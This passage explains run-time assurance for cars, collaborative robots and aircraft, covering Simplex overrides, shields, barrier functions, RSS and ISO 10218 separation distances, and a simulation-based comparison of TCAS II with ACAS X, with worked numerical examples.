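Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. One of its main forms, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and has three parts. A monitor watches the machine's state and the optimiser's proposed action. A backup controller, simple enough to verify, can bring the machine to a safe condition. A switch sends one of the two commands to the machine. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which amounts to this:

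- if the proposed action leads to a safe state at the next time step, use the proposed action;
- otherwise, use the backup action.

The monitor has to predict one step ahead because it runs at intervals. If it runs ten times a second, a car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres between checks.

The controller under supervision can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

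The switching rule depends on what counts as a safe state. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set from the smaller safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no limit, while the safe set contains only the states from which the machine can stay within its limits from then on. A monitor that checks only the constraint set raises the alarm too late to prevent a violation.

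All the overrides in this section require that, from every state the layer permits, the backup can still keep the system safe with the braking, steering or thrust the machine actually has. Control theorists call a set of states with this property viable, or control invariant.

Designers can work out the safe set in advance, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable for complex machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted next state and check that the machine stays within its limits until it reaches a condition that is safe indefinitely. For many ground vehicles this is standing still in a safe place, and for an aircraft it may be flying in a circle. The simulation is easy to update when the surroundings change, but small errors in the model matter more the further ahead the simulation runs. It also checks only a finite number of points along the path,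 so it does not prove that the machine stays within its limits between them.

### The last moment to brake

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup is to brake in a straight line. With speed v, delay t before the brakes act and deceleration b, the car needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The override must act by the time the obstacle is 50 metres away, however highly the utility function scores carrying on. If it acts later, it can only reduce the impact speed.

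Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The stopping distance becomes 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 metres, but an override that still assumes 5 m/s² acts at 50 metres. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond, brakes over the remaining 40 and hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 km/h. This happens even though the monitor, the switch and the backup all work correctly, because the proof is valid only for a car that can brake at 5 m/s² or more.

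### Shields and barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the optimiser's action, whereas a shield removes the unsafe actions and lets the optimiser choose among the rest. Suppose the car is 62 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, chooses a new action every half second and has its good brakes again. The following table shows its position after each possible action and the distance the backup would then need to stop.

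| Action for the next half second | Distance left (m) | Distance the backup needs (m) | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 51.75 | 54.6 | Removes it |
| Hold speed | 52.0 | 50.0 | Permits it |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 52.25 | 45.6 | Permits it |

The weights still determine whether the car holds its speed or brakes gently. If it holds its speed, the shield will remove that option too half a second later.

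Control barrier functions do the same for actions that vary continuously. The designer defines a margin h(x) that is zero or more in every safe state x and negative elsewhere. The controller may then choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h(x),

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as the margin does, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

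For the car, ignoring the delay, a suitable margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/(2b). If a is the car's acceleration, with braking negative, the margin changes at a rate of −v − v·a/b. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

a ≤ b·(γ·h/v − 1).

At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, with b = 5, the margin is 20 metres. If γ is 1 per second, the limit on acceleration is 0, so the car may hold its speed but not increase it. If γ is 0.5, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If γ is 2, it may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². A larger γ therefore means later and sharper intervention. When the margin reaches zero, the limit is −5 m/s² for every γ, which is full braking.

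The controller then solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the acceleration a that minimises

(a − a_proposed)²

while meeting the barrier condition and the physical limits of the brakes and engine. If the optimiser proposes 1 m/s² and the limit is 0, the car holds its speed. If the proposal already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. The problem has a solution in every safe state only if the safe set is viable. With brakes of 3 m/s², the true margin at 60 metres would be −6.7 metres, and no choice of γ could repair that.

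### A distance rule for cars

Obstacles on the road usually move, so a rule for traffic has to include assumptions about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the company Mobileye, proposed such a rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They observe that a car boxed in on a motorway cannot ensure that nobody hits it, so RSS aims only to keep a car from causing an accident. Its five principles include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more a way to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than a method of driving.

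For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The most the rear car may accelerate during that time is a, and b_r is the least it will brake afterwards. The hardest the front car may brake is b_f.

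Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_r = 5 and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and 44.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The minimum distance is therefore 29.35 metres, compared with 54.35 metres behind a stationary car under the same rule.

When the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. RSS calls this the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the one in front. The car starts at a safe distance. When the distance becomes unsafe, there is by definition just enough room for the proper response, which ends with the car either at a safe distance or stopped. The same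 argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule, using the invariant (a property that holds at every step) that the cars keep enough distance to stop before colliding.

The rule also avoids conflicts between hard constraints, which can leave a controller with no permitted action. Each nearby car imposes only an upper limit on acceleration, so the controller can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. This depends on careful drafting. If the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, that requirement could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

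The proof assumes that the front car does not reverse and never brakes harder than b_f. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres. A rear car that started at the minimum distance and used all the acceleration the rule allows would hit it at about 7 metres per second. Setting b_f very high would cover almost every case, but the rear car would have to keep its distance as if every moving car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

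The main criticism concerns this choice of values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that conditions vary so much, and a car knows them so imperfectly, that it is hard to guarantee safety while leaving the car reasonably free to drive. In the example above, if the rear car's braking drops to 3 m/s² but the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance doubles to 58.75 metres. A car that always kept that distance would waste a lot of road space in dry weather, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

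The 2017 paper had already proposed a partial answer, that regulators should set the values and could set different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. This makes regulators accountable for the assumptions, which seems better than leaving each manufacturer to choose privately. However, the car still has to recognise which conditions it is in. The 2019 critique similarly notes that if driving conditions are divided into small sets with separate values, the car may select a set that does not match the road it is on. A distance rule with context-dependent values needs a context classifier, just as context-dependent weights do, and a classification error can invalidate the guarantee.

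### A distance rule for robots near people

The protective separation distance for robots uses the same reasoning, with a person in place of the front car. With the person's and the robot's movements written out, its formula is

S_p = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at v_r. The robot takes T_r to react and T_s to stop. As before, the other terms account for braking distance, a reaching hand and position errors.

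*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small workspace: v_h = 0.8 and v_r = 0.3 metres per second, T_r = 0.08 and T_s = 0.15 seconds, C = 0.08 metres, and 0.02 metres for each Z. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, S_s is about 0.02 metres and the total distance is 0.35 metres. The person's movement accounts for over half of that. The total would be 0.53 metres for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and 0.86 metres for a person running at 3 metres per second.

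The robot's rule therefore assumes a maximum speed for the person, as RSS assumes maximum braking for the front car. The robot's rule is more cautious in one respect, because it also assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot and does not try to avoid it.

In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which now contains this rule, with the 2011 edition. The 2025 edition sets minimum reliability levels for specific safety functions, and requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes for their software settings. These protections are sensible because changing one stored number, such as the assumed walking speed, would weaken the rule without changing its formula.

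Many robot cells apply the rule through zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when somebody enters the inner field and runs at full speed when both fields are clear. When somebody is only in the outer field, the robot's speed rises in proportion to their distance from the inner field's boundary. If the boundaries were at 1 and 3 metres, the robot would run at half speed with a person at 2 metres.

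The controller can also solve the formula for the highest speed at which the robot could still stop in time, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used this version as their baseline in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Their settings were a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a buffer of 0.25 metres. With these settings, the robot may approach at about 1 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, and it must stop at about half a metre.

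They argue that the rule stops the robot far too often because it assumes the person keeps approaching at constant speed. They replaced it with a barrier function that uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during an emergency stop. They tested two controllers with this barrier. One changes the robot's planned acceleration as little as possible. The other can also slow the robot along its path, and limits how far it may stray from that path. Each ran a simulated pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements.

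| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed rule | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier, least change to the planned acceleration | 994 | 62.91% |
| Barrier, with slowing and a limit on straying | 789 | 92.91% |

The gain in throughput is very large. The controller that made the smallest correction at each instant also swung widely around the person and into their workspace, so it did not minimize the overall disturbance.

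The safety evidence is weaker. In a test on a real arm, the margin fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the robot, and at times the robot was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse quickly enough. The mathematical guarantee of safety that Parma and colleagues claim for their framework holds only while the person moves as predicted and the arm can carry out the correction. They suggest a larger buffer to cover prediction errors, which would reduce the gain in speed.

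The optimisation can also fail. It missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about 30 times in a 15,000-second run, and the controller then repeated its previous command. If the problem has no solution, the controller brakes as hard as it can. The standard rule needs neither fallback, because it only evaluates a formula. For a plant where people rarely come near the arm, the slower rule may still be the better choice.

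### Replacing the optimiser

The strongest practical reason for a separate override is that engineers can change the optimiser without repeating the safety argument. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show statistically that a car causes no more than one fatality in a billion hours, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance avoids this because the proof concerns only the override, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

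*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the claim is true. In the paper, a generator is anything that proposes actions, such as a learned policy or an optimiser. A gate admits or rejects its proposals, and a backup takes over when none pass.

They begin with a common design that fails. Suppose the gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. A planner that scores many paths may submit its favourite, then its second choice, and so on until one passes. If k proposals are all unsafe and the tests err independently, the chance that one gets through is

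1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

If each proposal has a 5% chance of being wrongly admitted and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong admission is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. If the errors always coincide, retrying adds no risk, but if they never do, a wrong admission is certain within 20 proposals. Replacing a planner that makes one proposal with one that makes 50 can therefore raise the risk without any change to the gate.

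The gate can avoid this problem by computing the whole set of actions it will permit before it considers any proposal. The relevant error is then the probability that this set contains an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this is exactly the highest probability of an unsafe action that any generator can cause, even one that knows the true state of the world and is trying to cause harm. A barrier condition and a shield that checks every action on its list both compute such a set.

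Over a whole period of operation, the probability of breaking the safety limit is then at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that the machine's true state ever falls outside the range the sensors indicate. Each ε is the probability that the gate miscalculates at one step. The last term, η, is the risk left over from the design stage, including the risk that the backup fails. With ten checks a second and an error probability of one in a million each time, the ε terms alone add 3.6% to the bound for an hour's driving. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a gate that uses a fixed calculation, such as the braking formula, with no random sampling. This makes every ε zero.

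The bound holds for any optimiser, provided that the optimiser can reach the motors only through the gate and that nothing it reports can enlarge the permitted set. But η must also hold for every optimiser, including one that triggers the backup constantly. A backup that can handle one emergency a year may fail if it is triggered every minute. The theory covers only a single gate, so it does not automatically extend to a vehicle that checks its steering and braking separately.

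Estimating Γ correctly is harder than it looks. A designer might give each of 13 measured quantities a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain their true values only 51% of the time.

Poor visibility sets a more basic limit. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and the sensors can barely tell the two apart. Wan and colleagues prove that

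α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the probability of permitting the action when it is unsafe, β is the probability of refusing it when it is safe, and δ measures how well the observations separate the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. In fog, a car might have to distinguish an empty road from one with a pedestrian on it, with δ = 0.1. If it is to keep going 95% of the time when the road is empty, β is at most 0.05, and the probability of keeping going when somebody is there is at least 85%. No gate can do better with the same sensors. The car can still be safe if it slows to a speed that suits both situations, hands over to the backup, or stays off roads where the ambiguity can arise.

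The optimiser can therefore change freely, but only under stricter conditions than engineers usually state. The gate must certify a whole set of actions, the sensors must be able to support that decision, and the backup must work however often the system uses it.

### A backup that fails its own check

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) show what can happen to the last of these conditions. They trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, because fewer updates reduce computing and communication. An override predicts the machine's state at the next update. If it predicts that the machine will tilt too far, a standard linear controller takes over and updates at the shortest permitted interval.

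They checked whether the backup, when it holds each command for that interval, always prevents an energy-like measure of the machine's deviation from growing. The backup passed for an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in two dimensions. It failed for a quadrotor in three dimensions, where it updated every 0.04 seconds but needed to update at least about every 0.037 seconds to be stable. In the linear model, some deviations grow by a factor of 1.19 at each update under the backup's control, so they double in about 0.16 seconds.

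The override therefore stayed active without a certificate. Haroon and colleagues kept this interval deliberately, to see whether training alone would keep the drone within its limits. It did in all their tests, including those with 30% more or less mass and with disturbances to the thrust, and the trained controller never triggered the override. This is encouraging evidence about the trained controller, but because the backup never had to act, an operator could not tell from the record of zero interventions whether it was sound or unstable.

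Even where the backup passed, the certificate covers only a linear approximation of each machine near its balance point. It applies to the combined measure of deviation, which can fall while the tilt itself briefly grows. Where the backup failed, the remedies are ordinary engineering, such as a shorter interval or a backup designed for the existing one, but someone has to run the check to learn that they are needed.

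### Confidence thresholds as overrides

The confidence threshold in Tota's framework, for example 0.90 for a robot with people nearby, is also an override. The controller's estimate of its own reliability triggers it, whereas a distance rule uses measured distances and speeds.

This works only if the estimate is calibrated, meaning that decisions reported with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Suppose the robot reports 0.95 on 1,000 decisions. If it is calibrated, about 50 of them are wrong. If it is right only 80% of the time, about 200 are wrong, and all of them pass the threshold of 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would not stop any of them. An underconfident robot is safer, but it enters its safe state when it doesn't need to.

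In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using test results to calibrate the thresholds of a Simplex-style layer. They also want each learned component to report the conditions under which its estimates should hold, and an "unknown" or degraded status when those conditions fail. This is a clear improvement on reporting a number alone. However, the calibration only reflects the situations tested, and a controller is most likely to be wrongly confident in situations the tests left out.

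A new optimiser can also make the calibration unreliable, because it puts the machine in different situations. Wan and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees calibrated on one controller's behaviour do not automatically carry over to another. A confidence threshold therefore weakens the main advantage of a separate override.

Using low confidence to rule out actions that the gate would otherwise permit only shrinks the permitted set, which does no harm as long as the backup is sound. Waiving a safety check because the controller reports high confidence, however, is a bypass, since a faulty controller that always reported maximum confidence would skip the check every time. A robot arm can reasonably slow down when its confidence drops to 0.80, but a confidence of 0.99 should not let it come closer to a person than the distance rule allows.

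### What intervention costs

An override that acts too readily can end up giving no protection, because people switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no collision ahead. Its developers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, much as collision avoidance systems limit their advisories near the ground. It also does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

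To define a needless intervention, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. With zero seconds to spare, the aircraft would just scrape the ground, so the override has 1.5 seconds in which to act. For low flying, pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety buffers, which gives less protection.

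The Simplex design can also cause rapid switching between the backup and the optimiser. Suppose a car follows a lorry at the minimum distance of 29 metres. The backup brakes hard just below that distance and the optimiser speeds up again just above it, so the car may alternate between the two many times a minute. This wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. The usual remedy is to keep the backup in control until the gap has grown to, say, 35 metres, or until some other release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground ahead. A barrier function mostly avoids the switching by adjusting the action gradually, but it needs more computation.

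An override usually also reduces performance, as the 41 laps of the standard robot rule show, but not always. When Haroon and colleagues removed the override during training and use, their controllers did worse. The researchers wanted long intervals between updates, but the average fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for the cart and pole. The override had let the controllers learn to use long intervals while keeping both systems balanced.

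They also replaced the override with a penalty in the controller's reward, which in effect turned the rule into a weight. With the penalty, the intervals on the three simpler machines were 21% to 52% shorter, and the controllers broke the safety condition in up to 35% of cases. The override guarantees no violations because the backup replaces every action that the condition forbids. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, where they used a different learning algorithm, the penalty worked as well as the override and led to no violations.

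## Simulated encounters between aircraft: written rules against an optimised table

Like Auto GCAS, the collision avoidance system on an airliner has to act in time to prevent a crash, but pilots may stop trusting it if it acts too often. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry TCAS II, a version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that follows written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its decisions in a table that a computer optimised to minimise a weighted sum of penalties. Both systems issue resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. Researchers can compare them by running both on the same flight paths.

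### How TCAS II picks an advisory

Once a second, TCAS II uses radio signals to measure the distance r to each nearby aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), published by the European air traffic management organisation, describes the two tests that follow. The range test estimates the time to the closest approach from the distance and the closing speed v:

τ = (r − D²/r) / v

D is a safety distance. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet it is 0.55 nautical miles, and an intruder passes the test when τ falls below 25 seconds. Two aircraft closing head-on at 540 knots reach that threshold when they are 3.8 nautical miles apart, and two closing at 36 knots in a slow overtake reach it at 0.69 nautical miles. Without the D term, the slow intruder would not pass the test until it was 0.25 nautical miles away.

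The altitude test checks whether the aircraft are within 600 feet of each other vertically or will soon be at the same altitude. If the intruder passes both tests, TCAS II first picks a direction. It assumes the pilot responds after 5 seconds, accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity and settles at 1,500 feet per minute.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level, and the intruder is 200 feet higher and 25 seconds away. The lower aircraft can climb or descend about 460 feet in that time, so it would pass 660 feet below the intruder by descending but only 260 feet above it by climbing. TCAS II therefore selects a descent. It then selects the mildest advisory that gives enough separation, which at this altitude is 350 feet. "Do not climb" would leave only 200 feet, so the system issues an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If the intruder were 500 feet above the lower aircraft,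 "do not climb" would be enough.

Many other rules modify this procedure. TCAS II avoids sending an aircraft through the intruder's altitude if the other direction gives enough separation. It suppresses an advisory when a reliable estimate shows that the two aircraft will pass far apart horizontally. It usually waits at least 5 seconds before reversing an advisory and 10 before weakening one. The thresholds also change with altitude. For example, the time limit in the range test rises from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 at cruising altitude.

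Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain that many of these rules compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who don't respond as assumed. They report that 51% of the advisories recorded in the United States came from aircraft that were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other in visual conditions. TCAS II treats any separation below 600 feet at those altitudes as too small, so it often issues an advisory when nothing has gone wrong.

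### How ACAS X picks an advisory

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed much of the logic. The design treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. Each state combines the relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical rates, the time to closest approach and any advisory already in force, which gives up to 10 million states. A model gives the probability of each next state under each advisory, allowing for irregular flight paths and pilots who respond slowly.

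A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, carries a large cost. Issuing, reversing or strengthening an advisory carries a small one. The computer looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost in every state. It works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass, using

Jₙ(s) = min over a of [c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Jₙ₋₁(s′)],

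where Jₙ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with n steps left, c(a) is the cost of action a, and P gives the probability of each next state s′. This method is called dynamic programming.

In an invented example, an aircraft will pass an intruder in two steps, and altitude is measured in whole levels. The penalty is 100 for ending on the intruder's level and 8 for each step under an advisory. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays on its level with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.25 each. Under a climb advisory, it rises one level with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays on its level.

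With one step left, an aircraft on the intruder's level has an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = 50 if it waits and 8 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 if it climbs. Climbing is better, so the state's cost is 28. One level higher, the expected cost is 8 for climbing and 25 for waiting. Two levels higher, it is 0 for waiting. The calculation for two steps left uses these results, so waiting on the intruder's level then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 8 = 18.

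| Position | One step left: wait | One step left: climb | Two steps left: wait | Two steps left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the intruder's level | 50 | **28** | **18** | 20 |
| One level above | 25 | **8** | 11 | **9.6** |
| Two levels above | **0** | 8 | **2** | 8 |

The lower cost in each pair is in bold. For an aircraft below the intruder, the same figures apply to descending. With two steps left, it is best to climb when one level above the intruder, but to wait when on the same level. Half the time the aircraft drifts off that level without an advisory, and a single step under an advisory is then enough. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar gap in their optimised logic, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are almost at the same altitude, waiting to see which ends up higher can be best because it avoids some unnecessary advisories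 and some that would later need reversing.

The result depends on the costs. If a step under an advisory costs 5 instead of 8, an aircraft on the intruder's level does better to climb at once, with an expected cost of 14 rather than 15. It then spends both steps under an advisory and has a 4% chance of a near collision, whereas waiting first means only one step under an advisory but a 10% chance. The two choices are equal at an advisory cost of 6, where the extra step costs as much as the six percentage points of risk it removes. ACAS X therefore uses a weighted sum that trades safety against other aims, as the robot arm's utility function does, although its designers gave a near collision a very high cost.

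In flight, ACAS X uses sensor readings to assign probabilities to the possible states, then weights the costs in the table by those probabilities. Suppose the example has two steps left and an advisory cost of 8, and the aircraft is 70% likely to be on the intruder's level and 30% likely to be one level above. Waiting then costs 15.9 and climbing 16.9, so the system waits. It would advise a climb if the chance of being on the same level were below about 41%. TCAS II instead uses a single best estimate of the position.

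In 2012, the optimisation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

### Written rules that remain in ACAS X

In ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, decisions also depend on costs that the software adds to the table's values during flight, according to EUROCONTROL's guide. Some of these costs depend on the aircraft's own situation. For example, ACAS Xa, like TCAS II, issues no resolution advisories close to the ground. Other costs depend on information the two aircraft have exchanged.

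That exchange follows a written protocol. When one aircraft issues an advisory against another that also has a collision avoidance system, it sends a message telling the other not to climb or not to descend. If both choose the same direction at the same time, the one with the higher identification number has to reverse its choice. Kochenderfer and colleagues kept this protocol from TCAS because aircraft using the two systems will fly in the same airspace for years.

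The table also covers only one intruder at a time, so separate logic has to combine the results when there are several. In rare cases, an aircraft may receive an instruction not to climb from one aircraft and an instruction not to descend from another, and may then have to level off.

The designers also fixed the list of possible advisories in advance, mostly by copying TCAS II. ACAS Xa cannot recommend a turn, however good it might be. Advisories end under the same conditions as in TCAS II, and terrain warnings take priority. Another rule allows ACAS Xa to use the satellite positions that other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B only while its own radio measurements confirm them.

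ACAS Xa drops some of the older rules. It has no minimum time before it may reverse or weaken an advisory, and its thresholds do not change in steps with altitude. The rule-based system therefore adapts to altitude more explicitly than the optimised one does.

### Fifteen months of tuning

Lincoln Laboratory's engineers still had to find costs that produced acceptable behaviour. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round the team simulated ACAS X and TCAS, listed where ACAS X did worse, ranked the problems and changed the costs. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

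The main safety measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The team estimated it from millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. By this measure, all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS.

The first version was nevertheless unacceptable. It issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude. In one encounter it reversed its instructions to pilots ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

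To fix this, the team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The infinite penalty is in effect a written rule that allows only one reversal, and TCAS already had such a rule for reversals prompted by the aircraft's movements. The first three versions also issued more climb and descend advisories than TCAS, so the team raised the general penalty for alerting and added another that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates. This favours advisories such as "level off", which often match what the pilots already intend.

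The last version reduced the risk ratio by 59%, from 3.60% to 1.48%. It itself caused about half as many near collisions. It also issued 28% fewer disruptive advisories, 53% fewer altitude crossings and about two-thirds fewer reversals. The reported reduction in all alerts for this version is 59% in the abstract and the summary of results, but 50% in the text.

Strengthened advisories were 6% more common with ACAS X than with TCAS, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that seems safe. TCAS more often starts with a strong advisory and relaxes it later. In the simulations, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

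In one encounter, an aircraft is descending towards another that is climbing, and both are about to level off 500 feet apart. TCAS tells the first aircraft to descend through the other's altitude, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X waits slightly longer and gives the first aircraft a single instruction to level off, which the pilots were going to do anyway.

The alert figures come from more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy US airports. TCAS had issued an advisory in each of these encounters, so the set excludes situations in which only ACAS X would have issued one. This biases the comparison towards finding a reduction. The figures are therefore good evidence that ACAS X removes many of TCAS's unnecessary advisories, but weaker evidence about how many new ones it adds.

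### A test in European traffic

A later European study largely avoided this bias. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared TCAS II version 7.1 with a revised ACAS Xa. From 12 million flight hours of radar data, the researchers kept every close encounter in which either system would have issued an advisory. Advisories fell from 1,624 with TCAS II to 638 with ACAS Xa, or by about 60%. They fell by 86% in encounters where one aircraft was levelling off 1,000 feet from another in level flight, a common cause of needless advisories in Europe.

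Radar data contains too few near collisions to measure safety, so EUROCONTROL generated 9 million encounters from a statistical model of the same traffic. In each, the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally, so only vertical manoeuvres could keep them apart. The simulated pilot responded as TCAS II assumes, after 5 seconds and with an acceleration of a quarter of g.

TCAS II had a risk ratio of 4.9%. ACAS Xa's was 4.2% against aircraft that do not broadcast their satellite positions and 3.7% against those that do. EUROCONTROL puts the safety benefit at 16% in the first case and 24% in the second.

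This gain came almost entirely from encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system. Without any system, the simulated encounters would have produced 3,835 near collisions. With TCAS II, about 188 remained, of which only about 4 were between two equipped aircraft. When both aircraft had a system and both pilots complied, the two designs did not differ significantly overall.

The results changed when one of the two pilots ignored the advisory. The risk ratio was then 3.9% with TCAS II and 2.1% with ACAS Xa, a reduction of about 47%. This fits the design of ACAS Xa, whose optimisation allows for a range of pilot responses, while TCAS II predicts a single response and corrects its advice later.

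ACAS Xa did worse in several conditions:

- Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, with both aircraft equipped and both pilots complying, the risk ratio rose from 0.36% to 0.40% with satellite positions and 0.46% without. In some encounters where the aircraft were climbing or descending together, ACAS Xa told one to level off in a way that required it to cross the other's altitude.
- In 86 very close encounters in the radar data, TCAS II failed to issue an advisory requiring a manoeuvre in 2 cases and ACAS Xa in 13. The aircraft in the additional cases were approaching each other very slowly.
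- Against aircraft without a system, ACAS Xa reversed its advisories more often, by 36% in the generated encounters. Between two equipped aircraft, it reversed them 82% less often.
- Pilots had less than 5 seconds' warning before an advisory against an unequipped aircraft in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS II.

EUROCONTROL judged these drawbacks acceptable. It calculated that if more than 1 in 18 pilots ignore their advisories, the benefit when a pilot does not comply outweighs the first drawback. Operational studies suggest that the proportion is higher than that. This is a reasonable argument about average risk, but two crews who both follow their advisories in that altitude band are slightly less safe with the new system. The risk is very small with either system.

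The missing advisories follow more directly from the costs. Expert groups in the United States and Europe accepted them as part of the trade-off for fewer alerts. EUROCONTROL found no substantial effect on collision risk in its simulations, but recommended telling pilots that another aircraft may come very close without triggering an advisory.

### Why the figures differ

The following table brings together the main comparisons. The 2018 figures come from FAA studies that EUROCONTROL cites in its guide.

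| Comparison | Risk ratio, TCAS II | Risk ratio, ACAS X | Reported reduction in risk | Reported reduction in advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2012 | 8.96% | 4.80% | 47% | 40% |
| US, 2013 | 3.60% | 1.48% | 59% | 59% |
| US, 2018 | – | – | 20% | 65% |
| Europe, 2022 | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% | 16–24% | 60% |

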